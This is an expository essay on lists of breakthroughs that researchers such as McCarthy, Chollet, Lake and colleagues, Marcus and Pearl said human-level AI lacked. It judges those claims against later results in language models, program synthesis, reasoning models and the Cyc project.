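# Lists of Missing Breakthroughs on the Way to Human-Level AI, and What Became of Them

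## What an entry on such a list claims

Human-level AI could do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do, about as well as they do them. Researchers have aimed at it since the middle of the twentieth century, and some have occasionally listed what is still missing. Each list names abilities or mechanisms that its author thinks AI lacks and needs to reach human level. Lists from before 2020 are particularly interesting now because AI has changed enough since then that they can be checked.

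Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave a compact example when discussing the book *Human Compatible* (2019) in an interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. Russell named four breakthroughs that human-level AI still needed:

- Machines must understand human language in earnest, where existing ones did so superficially.
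- They must manage their own computation, so that what they think about is useful for what they need to do.
- They must learn cumulatively, using the concepts and theories they already have to learn from new information.
- They must reason and plan over long time scales.

By December 2026 AI can do much that it could not do then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with gaps in taste and judgment. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard the research organisation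 Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

Anyone who puts an item on such a list makes three claims about it, and how much of Russell's list still holds depends on which claim one considers. Someone who lists long-range planning, for example, claims that the machines of the time cannot do it (the lack), that no machine will reach human level without it (the need), and that more of the existing method will not produce it, so somebody has to think of something new (the new idea).

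These claims rest on different evidence. Anyone with access to current systems can check whether they lack an ability, provided there is a fair test for it. It is harder to show that something is needed, especially when an entry names a mechanism rather than an ability. For example, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought Go programs were so weak because they could not divide a position into smaller positions, analyse each, and then analyse how they interact, as human players do. Ten years later, AlphaGo beat the world champion by combining search and learning. McCarthy was right that Go programs were weak, but nobody had to program in the mechanism he described for them to play well.

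The new-idea claim is a prediction about what a method will do at a size nobody has yet tried. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) supported it by observing that language systems already processed thousands of times more text than any human has ever read, and their understanding was still brittle. That is good evidence that such systems learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence that more data and computation would not help, since an inefficient learner may still reach human level.

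### The methods in question

Most of the later lists were responses to deep learning. A neural network turns its input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long row of numbers and passes them through many layers that each apply a simple transformation. Adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what each layer does. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. Because training works by small steps, the transformations have to be smooth. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, described this process in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras blog. He compared it to uncrumpling a ball of paper, one small movement at a time, until the things one wants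 to tell apart are separated.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Nobody has to label the training data, since the text itself contains the right answer at every point, so developers can use a large part of what people have written. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further to make it follow instructions or to specialise it. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

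Scaling means giving a method more computation, data and parameters without changing its basic design. It became a research strategy because the improvements turned out to be regular. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured the prediction error of language models of different sizes on program code outside their training data. The error followed (N / 59.2 million)^−0.13, where N is the number of parameters. By that formula, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the error by about 26 percent. Developers can use such a curve to estimate a model's error before building it, but the curve does not directly show which abilities appear at which level of error, which is the question the lists raise.

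Reinforcement learning can train a system without example answers to copy. The system acts, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Russell's examples include backgammon and Go, but the method also works on language models wherever a computer can check the result. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) had a model write sixteen solutions to each programming problem, and gave each program a reward of 1 if it earned full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. The model learns nothing from a problem if all sixteen attempts fail or all succeed, so the method mostly works on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The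 computation used for this reasoning is called test-time compute because it happens when someone asks a question, not during training.

### Writing computer programs

An entry in Chollet's May 2017 post contains all three claims. He asked readers to imagine hundreds of thousands or even millions of software product descriptions, each paired with the code engineers wrote to meet it. Even with this data, he argued, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and generate the code. Programming was one example of the tasks requiring reasoning, all of which he considered out of reach for such models "no matter how much data you throw at them". Even a sorting algorithm, he wrote, was tremendously hard for a network to learn. He argued that AI would have to move on to reasoning and abstraction to compete with human brains, and that more layers and more data could "only superficially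 palliate" the problem.

His reason was that a deep learning model is a chain of smooth transformations, and most programs one might want it to learn either have no practical equivalent in that form or have one that training won't find. In the companion post *The future of deep learning*, he suggested that the missing idea was program synthesis, in which a computer searches through possible source code until it finds some that meets a specification. He expected researchers to combine this with deep learning.

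The lack was real and lasted some years. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 164 small problems, each consisting of a description of a single function and tests that a correct version must pass. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, solved none of them. The team then trained smaller models of the same family further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8 percent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 13.2 percent for a version with 300 million. With a hundred attempts per problem, the larger model found a working solution to 70.2 percent. The models were still trained to predict the next piece of text, but on different data, which is close to the experiment that Chollet had said would fail.

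GPT models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017, a month after Chollet's post. I doubt that this timing defends the post, because Chollet's reasoning ruled out every network that is a chain of smooth transformations fitted to data in small steps, and the transformer is such a network.

The small size of the problems is a better defence. Some were no harder than simple job-interview questions, and the models had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations.

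Models trained with reinforcement learning could write harder programs. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several models on contests from the website CodeForces. GPT-4o, which had no training in extended reasoning, reached the 11th percentile of human competitors. The model o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, reached the 89th, and its successor o3 reached the 99.8th. The paper is also relevant to Chollet's candidate idea. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI's engineers built a search procedure around a version of o1 that generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by behaviour, and chose which to submit. The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64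 with a far simpler selection rule, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. During training, o3 had developed its own way to check a fast program, which was to write a slow but reliable one and compare their outputs.

At the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues' system scored 535.4, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. Contest problems come with precise specifications, though, and Chollet had in mind the descriptions that product managers write. Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2 is closer to that. Given a single prompt asking for a game console, the model worked out how to control a tiny keyboard with light-up keys, for which Mollick could find no public instructions, and wrote six playable games for it.

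Chollet described the networks of 2017 correctly but was wrong about what more data would do for them. The claim that a new idea was needed is wrong for short functions but holds up better for contest problems. The large gains on those came only when researchers applied reinforcement learning to long reasoning, though Chollet had proposed a different idea.

### Four verdicts

The programming example already calls for more than a yes or a no. Four verdicts cover the cases that come up:

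| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Closed mainly by scaling | Systems have the ability, and more data, computation and parameters account for most of the gain |
| Closed with a further idea added | Systems have the ability, but only since researchers added a method that scaling alone did not supply |
| Tests passed, ability disputed | Systems pass the tests that researchers chose to stand for the ability, and researchers disagree about whether this shows the ability itself |
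| Open | The best systems still fall clearly short of people |

Deciding whether an advance came from scaling or from a further idea takes some judgment. Large models differ from small ones in many details besides size, and a new idea often creates something new to scale. OpenAI, for example, found that o1 kept improving both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at the time of answering. One reasonable test is whether a larger version of the older method would have achieved the same result at a practical cost. It seems that it would have for writing short functions, but nobody has shown this for olympiad problems.

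Disputes over passed tests can arise because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models towards the benchmark, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*. On Epoch AI's work tasks, the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and they did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. Hong, Burnham and Bye count a score of 65 percent as a failed task because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

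None of the four verdicts settles whether human-level AI needs the ability in question. A human-level machine without that ability would show that it isn't needed, but without such a machine there are only partial cases such as Go.

### Why forecasters cared about the lists

Russell argues in his book that the bottleneck to human-level AI is algorithms, not hardware. He therefore rejects forecasts that estimate how much computation a human brain performs and extend the trend in computer speed until machines can match it. A faster computer would not produce human-level AI if nobody knew how to write the program.

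McCarthy had held the same view for a long time. In slides for a March 2004 talk, he asked whether more of the same would be enough, such as computers a thousand times faster, more facts of the same kind in the knowledge base Cyc, or bigger neural networks, and answered "No." In a 2007 article, he added that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He also wrote that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were required, and that therefore no one could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

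A list of missing breakthroughs can identify events for a forecaster to watch for without implying that they are far off. McCarthy left the timing open in 2004, when his estimate was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." In the getAbstract interview, Russell warned that breakthroughs can happen overnight. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of atomic energy as impossible on September 11, 1933, one day before Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction.

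The argument depends on the new-idea claim. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of *Human Compatible* but objected to this claim. In a summary of the book for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah wrote that powerful AI might come from learning alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs on Russell's list, and that this seemed to be the implicit belief behind the research at OpenAI and DeepMind. If learning alone can close a gap, growth in computing power does help predict when it will close, and the forecasters who extended hardware trends were looking at a relevant quantity.

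## 1958 to 1999: the lists of logic-based AI

In logic-based AI, a program stores its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and uses rules of inference to derive new sentences from them. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense*, presented in December 1958 at a conference in Teddington, England, describes such a program, the Advice Taker, which he had not yet written. He wanted people to be able to improve its behaviour just by telling it facts, without knowing how it worked. By his modest definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already has in memory.

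His example was a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The 17 premises include some general rules about what actions achieve, and also that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. The program was supposed to deduce from these that the person could get to the car by walking and then to the airport by driving, and should therefore start walking.

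The paper also lists five things a system would need to evolve human-level intelligence. It should be able to represent any behaviour, express interesting changes in behaviour simply, improve almost everything about itself (including how it improves), recognise partial success, and build reusable subroutines. McCarthy worked mainly on the second. He argued that a machine can discover an abstraction only if it can represent it simply, so a program can learn only what it could be told. He saw little hope in trying out arbitrary "nerve nets", an early name for neural networks, because so few of them would do anything interesting. Deep learning later avoided this problem by adjusting networks step by step to reduce their error, instead of trying them at random. McCarthy's reason for including partial success has held up better. Complete successes are rare on hard problems, and this still limits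 reinforcement learning on programming problems.

### Bar-Hillel's objection

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, said in the printed discussion that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". Some of his complaints were about the example, such as that a taxi might be cheaper and that McCarthy had left out the time of the flight. But his main objection was about relevance. He asked how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed as premises. He did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones.

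McCarthy's rough answer in the paper was to file facts under the goals they serve, so that a program with the goal of being somewhere would look up what it has on getting to places. He replied to Bar-Hillel that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy once someone had solved them. Adding complexity was not easy, and relevance remained a problem for logic-based AI for decades.

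Oliver Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition, thought McCarthy relied too much on deduction. He said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises. McCarthy answered that the logic would be faultless, even though nobody could guarantee the premises. Twenty years later, McCarthy was developing a kind of logic that lets a program withdraw its conclusions.

### The common sense informatic situation

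McCarthy gave a longer list in *From Here to Human-Level AI*. On *John McCarthy's Home Page* he dated it to August 1996 and wrote that it was the basis for an invited talk that November. He kept revising it. One web version cites a textbook from 1998, and another version, *From here to human-level AI* (2007), appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

The main claim of the 1996 paper is that a human-level system must be able to cope with what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation. People are normally in this situation, with incomplete information and no limit set in advance on which facts might matter. In a bounded informatic situation, somebody has already decided what to take into account. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's path from Newton's law of gravitation has decided to ignore the gas escaping from the comet. McCarthy thought that almost all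 AI programs up to then, and maybe all, had worked only in bounded situations.

He illustrated the difference with a physics exam question about how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner wants students to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom and calculate the height from the difference. But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. Grading these answers requires knowing about falling objects, shadows, string and janitors, and nobody could have written down all the relevant knowledge beforehand. Even the expected answer takes some common sense, since the student must infer that the examiner wants the barometer used in the conventional way.

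A program built for a bounded situation can do harm outside it. McCarthy gave the example of MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the untreated diarrhea long before that.

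### The entries

The paper's summary lists seven things that human-level AI needs, and the main text adds heuristics. The first of the seven is common sense knowledge, especially about the effects of actions and other events. For example, anyone who proposes dropping the barometer off the roof knows that it will fall, and probably also that it will break.

A program also needs a language for this knowledge. McCarthy called a language epistemologically adequate if it can express what a person or robot can find out about the world. Much of this knowledge involves concepts with no exact definition. For example, nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay definitely climbed it in 1953. A language that required an exact definition of the mountain couldn't express that fact.

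A description of a problem is elaboration tolerant if one can add to it without starting over. McCarthy's test case was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He wrote roughly 25 variations, each of which a person can understand from a single sentence. In one, a missionary can walk on water, and in another, only one missionary and one cannibal can row.

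In *LLM+AL*, Ishay and Lee (2025) tested language models from 2024 on 17 versions of the puzzle. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none, ChatGPT-4 solved three, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved seven. When ChatGPT-4 wrote Python programs to find the answers, it solved five, but on five others it wrongly reused its program for the standard puzzle. These models are now well out of date, but they failed in the way McCarthy had in mind, even though they contained no logical formulas.

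Nonmonotonic reasoning is reasoning in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, since whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when one adds another. But someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety can fly, and will drop the assumption on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy's method for handling such cases, circumscription, works by assuming that as few things as possible are abnormal. McCarthy used birds as an example in his 2004 slides:

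- Things do not fly unless they are abnormal in a first respect, and birds are abnormal in that respect.
- Birds fly unless they are abnormal in a second respect, and penguins are abnormal in that respect.
- Penguins do not fly unless they are abnormal in a third respect.

If nothing is abnormal except where these rules force it to be, then flies(x) ≡ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x), meaning that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins. McCarthy also wanted to use this kind of reasoning to get from an open situation to a bounded one, by assuming that only the things that appear relevant are relevant. He admitted that relevance would be difficult to formalise, and said that nonmonotonic logic had so far had moderate success.

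"Contexts as objects" means that a program can refer to a context and reason about it from outside. For example, the name Holmes refers to a judge in the context of American legal history and to his father, a poet, in the context of American literary history. To state that the poet was the judge's father, a program has to reason from outside both contexts and specify which Holmes it means in each.

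Introspection is a program's ability to examine its own internal states, for instance to judge whether it is using its thinking time well. Researchers now study this under the name metareasoning.

McCarthy thought the largest qualitative gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules of thumb a problem solver uses to decide where to look first. General theorem-proving programs could take on many kinds of problem but were very slow, while fast programs depended on tricks for one kind. He wanted a general program that could take advice about a particular field and then run at perhaps a twentieth of the speed of a specialised one. He had proposed giving the Advice Taker its heuristics as sentences, but wrote that in almost 40 years nobody, himself included, had managed to start on this.

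### Three problems about actions

The remaining entry, reasoning about actions, covers three problems that come up when one tries to write down what an action does.

The frame problem is how to avoid stating everything an action leaves unchanged. If a robot moves a block, the block keeps its colour and the other blocks stay where they are, but logic alone doesn't guarantee this. With 100 actions and 100 properties, a programmer might need close to 10,000 statements, most of them just to specify that a particular action doesn't change a particular property.

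The qualification problem is how to avoid listing every condition an action depends on. Wearing clothes is a precondition for airline travel, but McCarthy pointed out that a travel agent will not tell a customer to wear them. A reasoner has to assume that the unstated conditions hold unless there is evidence that they don't.

The ramification problem is how to deal with an action's side effects. Ishay and Lee use the example of a monkey holding a banana. Anything that moves the monkey also moves the banana, and one would rather not repeat this in the description of every way the monkey can move.

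By 2004 McCarthy considered all three problems significantly solved in situation calculus, his logical notation for actions and their effects. But philosophers had meanwhile given the frame problem a broader meaning. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had posed it as a problem of representing unchanging facts efficiently, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned it into one about knowledge and selection. In Dennett's thought experiment, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery but fails to infer that the bomb, which is on the same wagon, will come along. An improved robot is still working through irrelevant consequences of pulling the wagon when the bomb goes off. Dennett's version of the problem is much closer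 to Bar-Hillel's objection than to the problem of writing shorter axioms, and a better notation does not solve it.

### Problems to solve or parts to build

McCarthy preferred logic because he thought it had produced the best results, but he expected the problems on his list to "apply to any approach to human-level AI". He repeated the point in the abstract of a 1998 talk, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, and in the 2004 slides he named neural networks among those approaches.

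Work on language models offers some support for this. *ProRAC* (2025) examined the mistakes these models make when reasoning about actions. The models lost track of the state of objects, missed indirect effects, and ignored preconditions given in the prompt. The paper relates these mistakes to the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

However, at the end of the paper McCarthy doubted that a human-level program would have a separate structure for every problem on the list. He thought a logical program would probably need only its monotonic and nonmonotonic reasoning and a way of entering and leaving contexts. Particular functions and predicates could handle the rest.

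This matters for how one judges language models, which can suggest the string and the janitor when someone asks about the barometer, although nobody has programmed them with circumscription or a theory of contexts. The puzzle is so well known that a model may just be repeating answers from its training data, so unfamiliar variations would be a better test. If a model handled those too, McCarthy would have been right about the problem, as with Go, even though nobody had programmed in the solution. He allowed for this in 2004, writing that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding" that success through logic would bring. A model may also have structures that nobody programmed, because training may have produced something that serves the same function.

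### Cyc

If AI mainly lacks common sense knowledge, one fix is to write that knowledge down. Douglas Lenat started doing so in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that expert systems such as MYCIN were brittle because they had no general knowledge to fall back on when their specialised rules failed. The same lack made it hard to teach them anything new.

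For the second point, Lenat and colleagues drew on Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research. McCarthy had announced the Advice Taker as a joint project with Minsky, but in a footnote added in 1996 he called that description wishful thinking, since Minsky's approach was "quite different". In a 1984 essay, as Lenat and colleagues summarise it, Minsky held that people rarely learn something completely new. Instead, they find something similar they already know and record the exceptions, which is why a child might ask whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. If that is right, a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn easily.

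The team worked through encyclopedia articles, writing down the facts in each one and then whatever its author had assumed the reader already knew. McCarthy had given them an example of how much that can be: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. To do the same, a program needs to be given the facts that people only react to events they are aware of, that news of famous people spreads, and that the two men were enemies. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common sense entries. The team expected common sense to be large but finite for practical purposes, and guessed that after a few thousand articles they would need only about one new entry for every ten articles.

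Lenat's 1995 article *CYC* reports about a million handwritten axioms after a person-century of work. His examples include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table isn't a table. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reports that the total had reached tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. Staff checked each assertion by hand and tried to make it as general as possible. For instance, they might derive the rule that animals have heads from a sentence about a horse whose head was wet.

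Cyc used much of what McCarthy had asked for. Its rules held only by default, and contexts were objects that other rules could refer to. Lenat and Marcus illustrate its reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To work out whether the person is smiling, the program starts from the assumption that they are not and combines it with rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile" until it reaches a contradiction. The result is an argument that the person is smiling, but not a proof, since each rule has exceptions.

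Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any question, but it was too slow, so the team relied on specialised reasoning modules, 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat disclosed in a footnote that the team had switched off the general prover about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached it. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. This fits McCarthy's view that the biggest gap was in heuristics, and it supports Bar-Hillel's warning that having the facts in memory would not be enough.

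Lenat expected Cyc to eventually learn by reading and by running its own experiments. Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the project's cost at $200 million and concludes that this breakthrough never came. Liu also found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, though its developers' secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge. Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need to go beyond logic. Marcus drew a different lesson in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*. He thought somebody still had to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, though he did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a replacement for language models.

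Cyc counts against the idea that enough handwritten knowledge would let a program go on to learn by itself, though it doesn't show that common sense knowledge is unnecessary. McCarthy noted in the abstract of a 2005 talk, *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the web. Language models later learned a great deal from such text without starting from the handwritten knowledge base that Lenat had thought a learning program would need.

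## 2012 to 2019: the lists written in answer to deep learning

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that nearly halved the best previous error rate on ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into about a thousand categories. Neural networks then became the dominant method in speech recognition. In 2015, DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score, and played 29 of them at human level or better. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles at Go.

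Researchers who listed missing breakthroughs over the next few years accepted these results, but doubted that they showed much about intelligence. Nobody is born knowing Go, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other things too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) pointed out that we can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can get almost any level of skill by supplying enough data or building in enough knowledge. AlphaGo started with 28.4 million positions from human games and then learned from roughly 100 million games against itself, while Lee has probably played about 50,000 games in his life.

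### What people bring to a new task

The Go figures appear in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), four cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard. One of their main examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After the equivalent of 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer did after about two hours.

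A person who knows Frostbite can also play it with a different aim. The group's examples included getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by just a little, touching every floe exactly once, and dying as quickly as possible. DQN would have needed retraining for each of these, because it had learned which joystick movements lead to points. A person learns how the game works and can use that knowledge for any goal. The group called this kind of learning model building, as opposed to pattern recognition, and considered it central to human intelligence.

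A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since people come to Frostbite with years of experience and DQN started with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was their point. They wanted to know what people bring to a new task, and named six ingredients.

Infants already have two of them, one of which is intuitive physics. By two months, babies expect objects to hold together, to keep existing, and not to pass through one another. A learner who knows this doesn't have to discover it again in every new game. The group liked the theory that people run something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. Someone who looks at a tower of blocks can say whether it will fall, and what would happen if some of the blocks were made of lead or glued together. A network that has only learned to recognise unstable towers might need new training for each of these questions.

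The other is intuitive psychology, the understanding that people have goals and beliefs. Suppose one figure is moving towards a box and another gets in its way. A simple rule that classifies blocking as unfriendly would be wrong if the box contained something dangerous, because the second figure would be helping. If the first figure knew about the danger and wanted to go there anyway, the second would be being paternalistic. A list of rules for all such cases soon becomes unmanageable, whereas someone who thinks about what each figure wants and believes can handle them all. Intuitive psychology also makes it easier to learn from others. A beginner who sees an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite can infer that they are dangerous without ever seeing one kill the player.

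Three more ingredients explain how people learn so much from so little:

- Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts. Someone who sees a strange two-wheeled vehicle can think of it as two wheels, a platform, a post and handlebars.
- Causality, in the group's sense, means having a model that resembles the process behind what one sees. For a handwritten letter, this would be a sequence of pen strokes and not just a pattern of dark pixels.
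- Learning to learn means that earlier tasks speed up later ones. The group thought this worked best in combination with the other two, since knowledge of wheels helps only a learner who sees that the new vehicle has wheels.

The last ingredient is speed. Reasoning with such rich models takes a lot of computation, yet people understand a new scene in a fraction of a second. The group saw an important role for neural networks because a network can learn to guess the result of a slow calculation without going through the steps.

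Their claims were limited. They wrote about AI that learns and thinks as people do, and said the article had little bearing on AI that doesn't try to imitate people, an approach they considered perfectly reasonable. They took no position on whether the ingredients had to be built in or could be learned. They also said the list was incomplete. They left out language because they thought it builds on these abilities, which children have before they master language.

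They wanted researchers to combine the ingredients with deep learning. They also considered whether bigger datasets, richer tasks and far more computing power might be enough, and said this hope deserved "further exploration", though they were not sure it was realistic. They argued that evolution could try out many different brain structures, while training only adjusts the weights of a network whose structure researchers have already chosen. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a large network with a fixed structure can compute very different things depending on its weights.

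### Ten limits

Gary Marcus had been criticising neural networks since the 1990s. In January 2018, Marcus, in *Deep Learning*, set out ten limits of the method:

1. It needs a great deal of data. If someone explains that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, a listener can immediately work out whether a friend has one. Deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.
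2. What it learns is superficial and transfers poorly. Admirers said that DeepMind's Atari system had realised it could dig a tunnel through the wall in the game Breakout. But a more efficient successor failed when researchers merely changed the height of the paddle.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy. Sentences have clauses inside other clauses, but most language systems of the time treated a sentence as a string of words.
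4. It struggles with inferences that go beyond the text. A reader of "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" knows who is leaving whom.
5. It is opaque. Nobody can read the reasons for a medical diagnosis off millions of numerical weights.
6. It makes little use of existing knowledge. A network that learned to predict whether towers of blocks would fall had to work this out from pixels, although physicists have known the laws of motion for centuries. Marcus also discussed common sense under this heading. No training set, he wrote, tells you how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes.
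7. It cannot inherently distinguish causes from correlations. Taller children know more words, but growing doesn't teach them words.
8. It assumes a stable world. The rules of Go never change, whereas politics and the economy change all the time.
9. Its answers are often good but one can't fully trust them. One image system mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
10. It is hard to engineer with. Aircraft designers can build an engine from simpler parts that come with guarantees, and machine learning offers nothing comparable.

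Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". Marcus was describing the deep learning of 2018 and did not claim to have proved that it could never improve.

He traced many of the problems to one weakness, that networks could handle cases between their training examples but not cases outside them. In 1997 he had trained small networks to return whatever number he gave them, using only even numbers written in binary. They learned to do this for the even numbers in the training set and for some other even numbers. But when he gave them 15, they answered 14, where a person would have seen the rule and answered 15. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place.

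Marcus thought that deep learning was "not likely to disappear, nor should it". He compared it to a power screwdriver, which is useful but no substitute for a hammer. His main proposal was a hybrid in which deep learning would handle perception and a symbolic system would handle inference and abstraction. Symbolic systems use variables, so a formula such as *f* = *ma* works for any mass and acceleration, including ones nobody has tried, and the definition of a schmister works the same way.

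He also recommended borrowing ideas from developmental psychology and setting harder tests, such as answering open-ended questions about an arbitrary video. He was less hopeful about unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. He thought the usual kinds were useful but would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables. He was more interested in how children set themselves problems, as his daughter did when she decided to climb through the gap between the seat and the back of a chair.

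### The replies to Marcus

Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) describes the argument that followed on Twitter. Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of the machine learning conference NIPS, responded within a day or so with ten tweets and called Marcus's article disappointing. He objected that networks learn representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. A translation network, for example, reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates the translation, and he said this worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. He saw deep learning as a new style of programming and said researchers were still working out its reusable parts.

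Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich. He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. Some Reddit users complained that Marcus had ignored recent work on learning from few or no examples.

LeCun was partly right. Marcus described deep learning mainly as a way to classify patterns and mentioned most other uses only in a footnote, but within a few years its most important use was in language models, which learn from unlabeled text. However, Marcus had discussed unsupervised learning, and he was right that it would still need a lot of data.

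Other authors were more sympathetic. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning*, a survey from July 2018, called Marcus's paper important and repeated most of the limits and remedies it listed. *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018) took several of the concerns seriously and offered a different theory of intelligence, the "SP theory", as the answer. Almost three years after Marcus's paper, Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, discussed its main ideas again and worried, as Marcus had, that researchers preferred finding easy new applications to fixing the method's weaknesses.

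### Questions that observation cannot answer

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had spent decades developing a mathematics of cause and effect. Marcus had listed causality as one problem among ten, but Pearl thought it was the major obstacle to human-level AI, and that he could show why. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divided questions into three levels:

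- Association is about what one thing suggests about another, such as what a symptom says about a disease. Pearl wrote this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x.
- Intervention is about the effects of actions, such as whether a headache will go away if I take aspirin. Here he wrote P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody makes x happen.
- Counterfactuals are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. He wrote P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

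Answering a question requires information from the same level or a higher one. A shop's records may show that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss, but they don't show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because earlier price rises happened under different conditions. A drug trial can't show how the patients who took the drug would have done without it, because nobody can rerun the trial on the same people.

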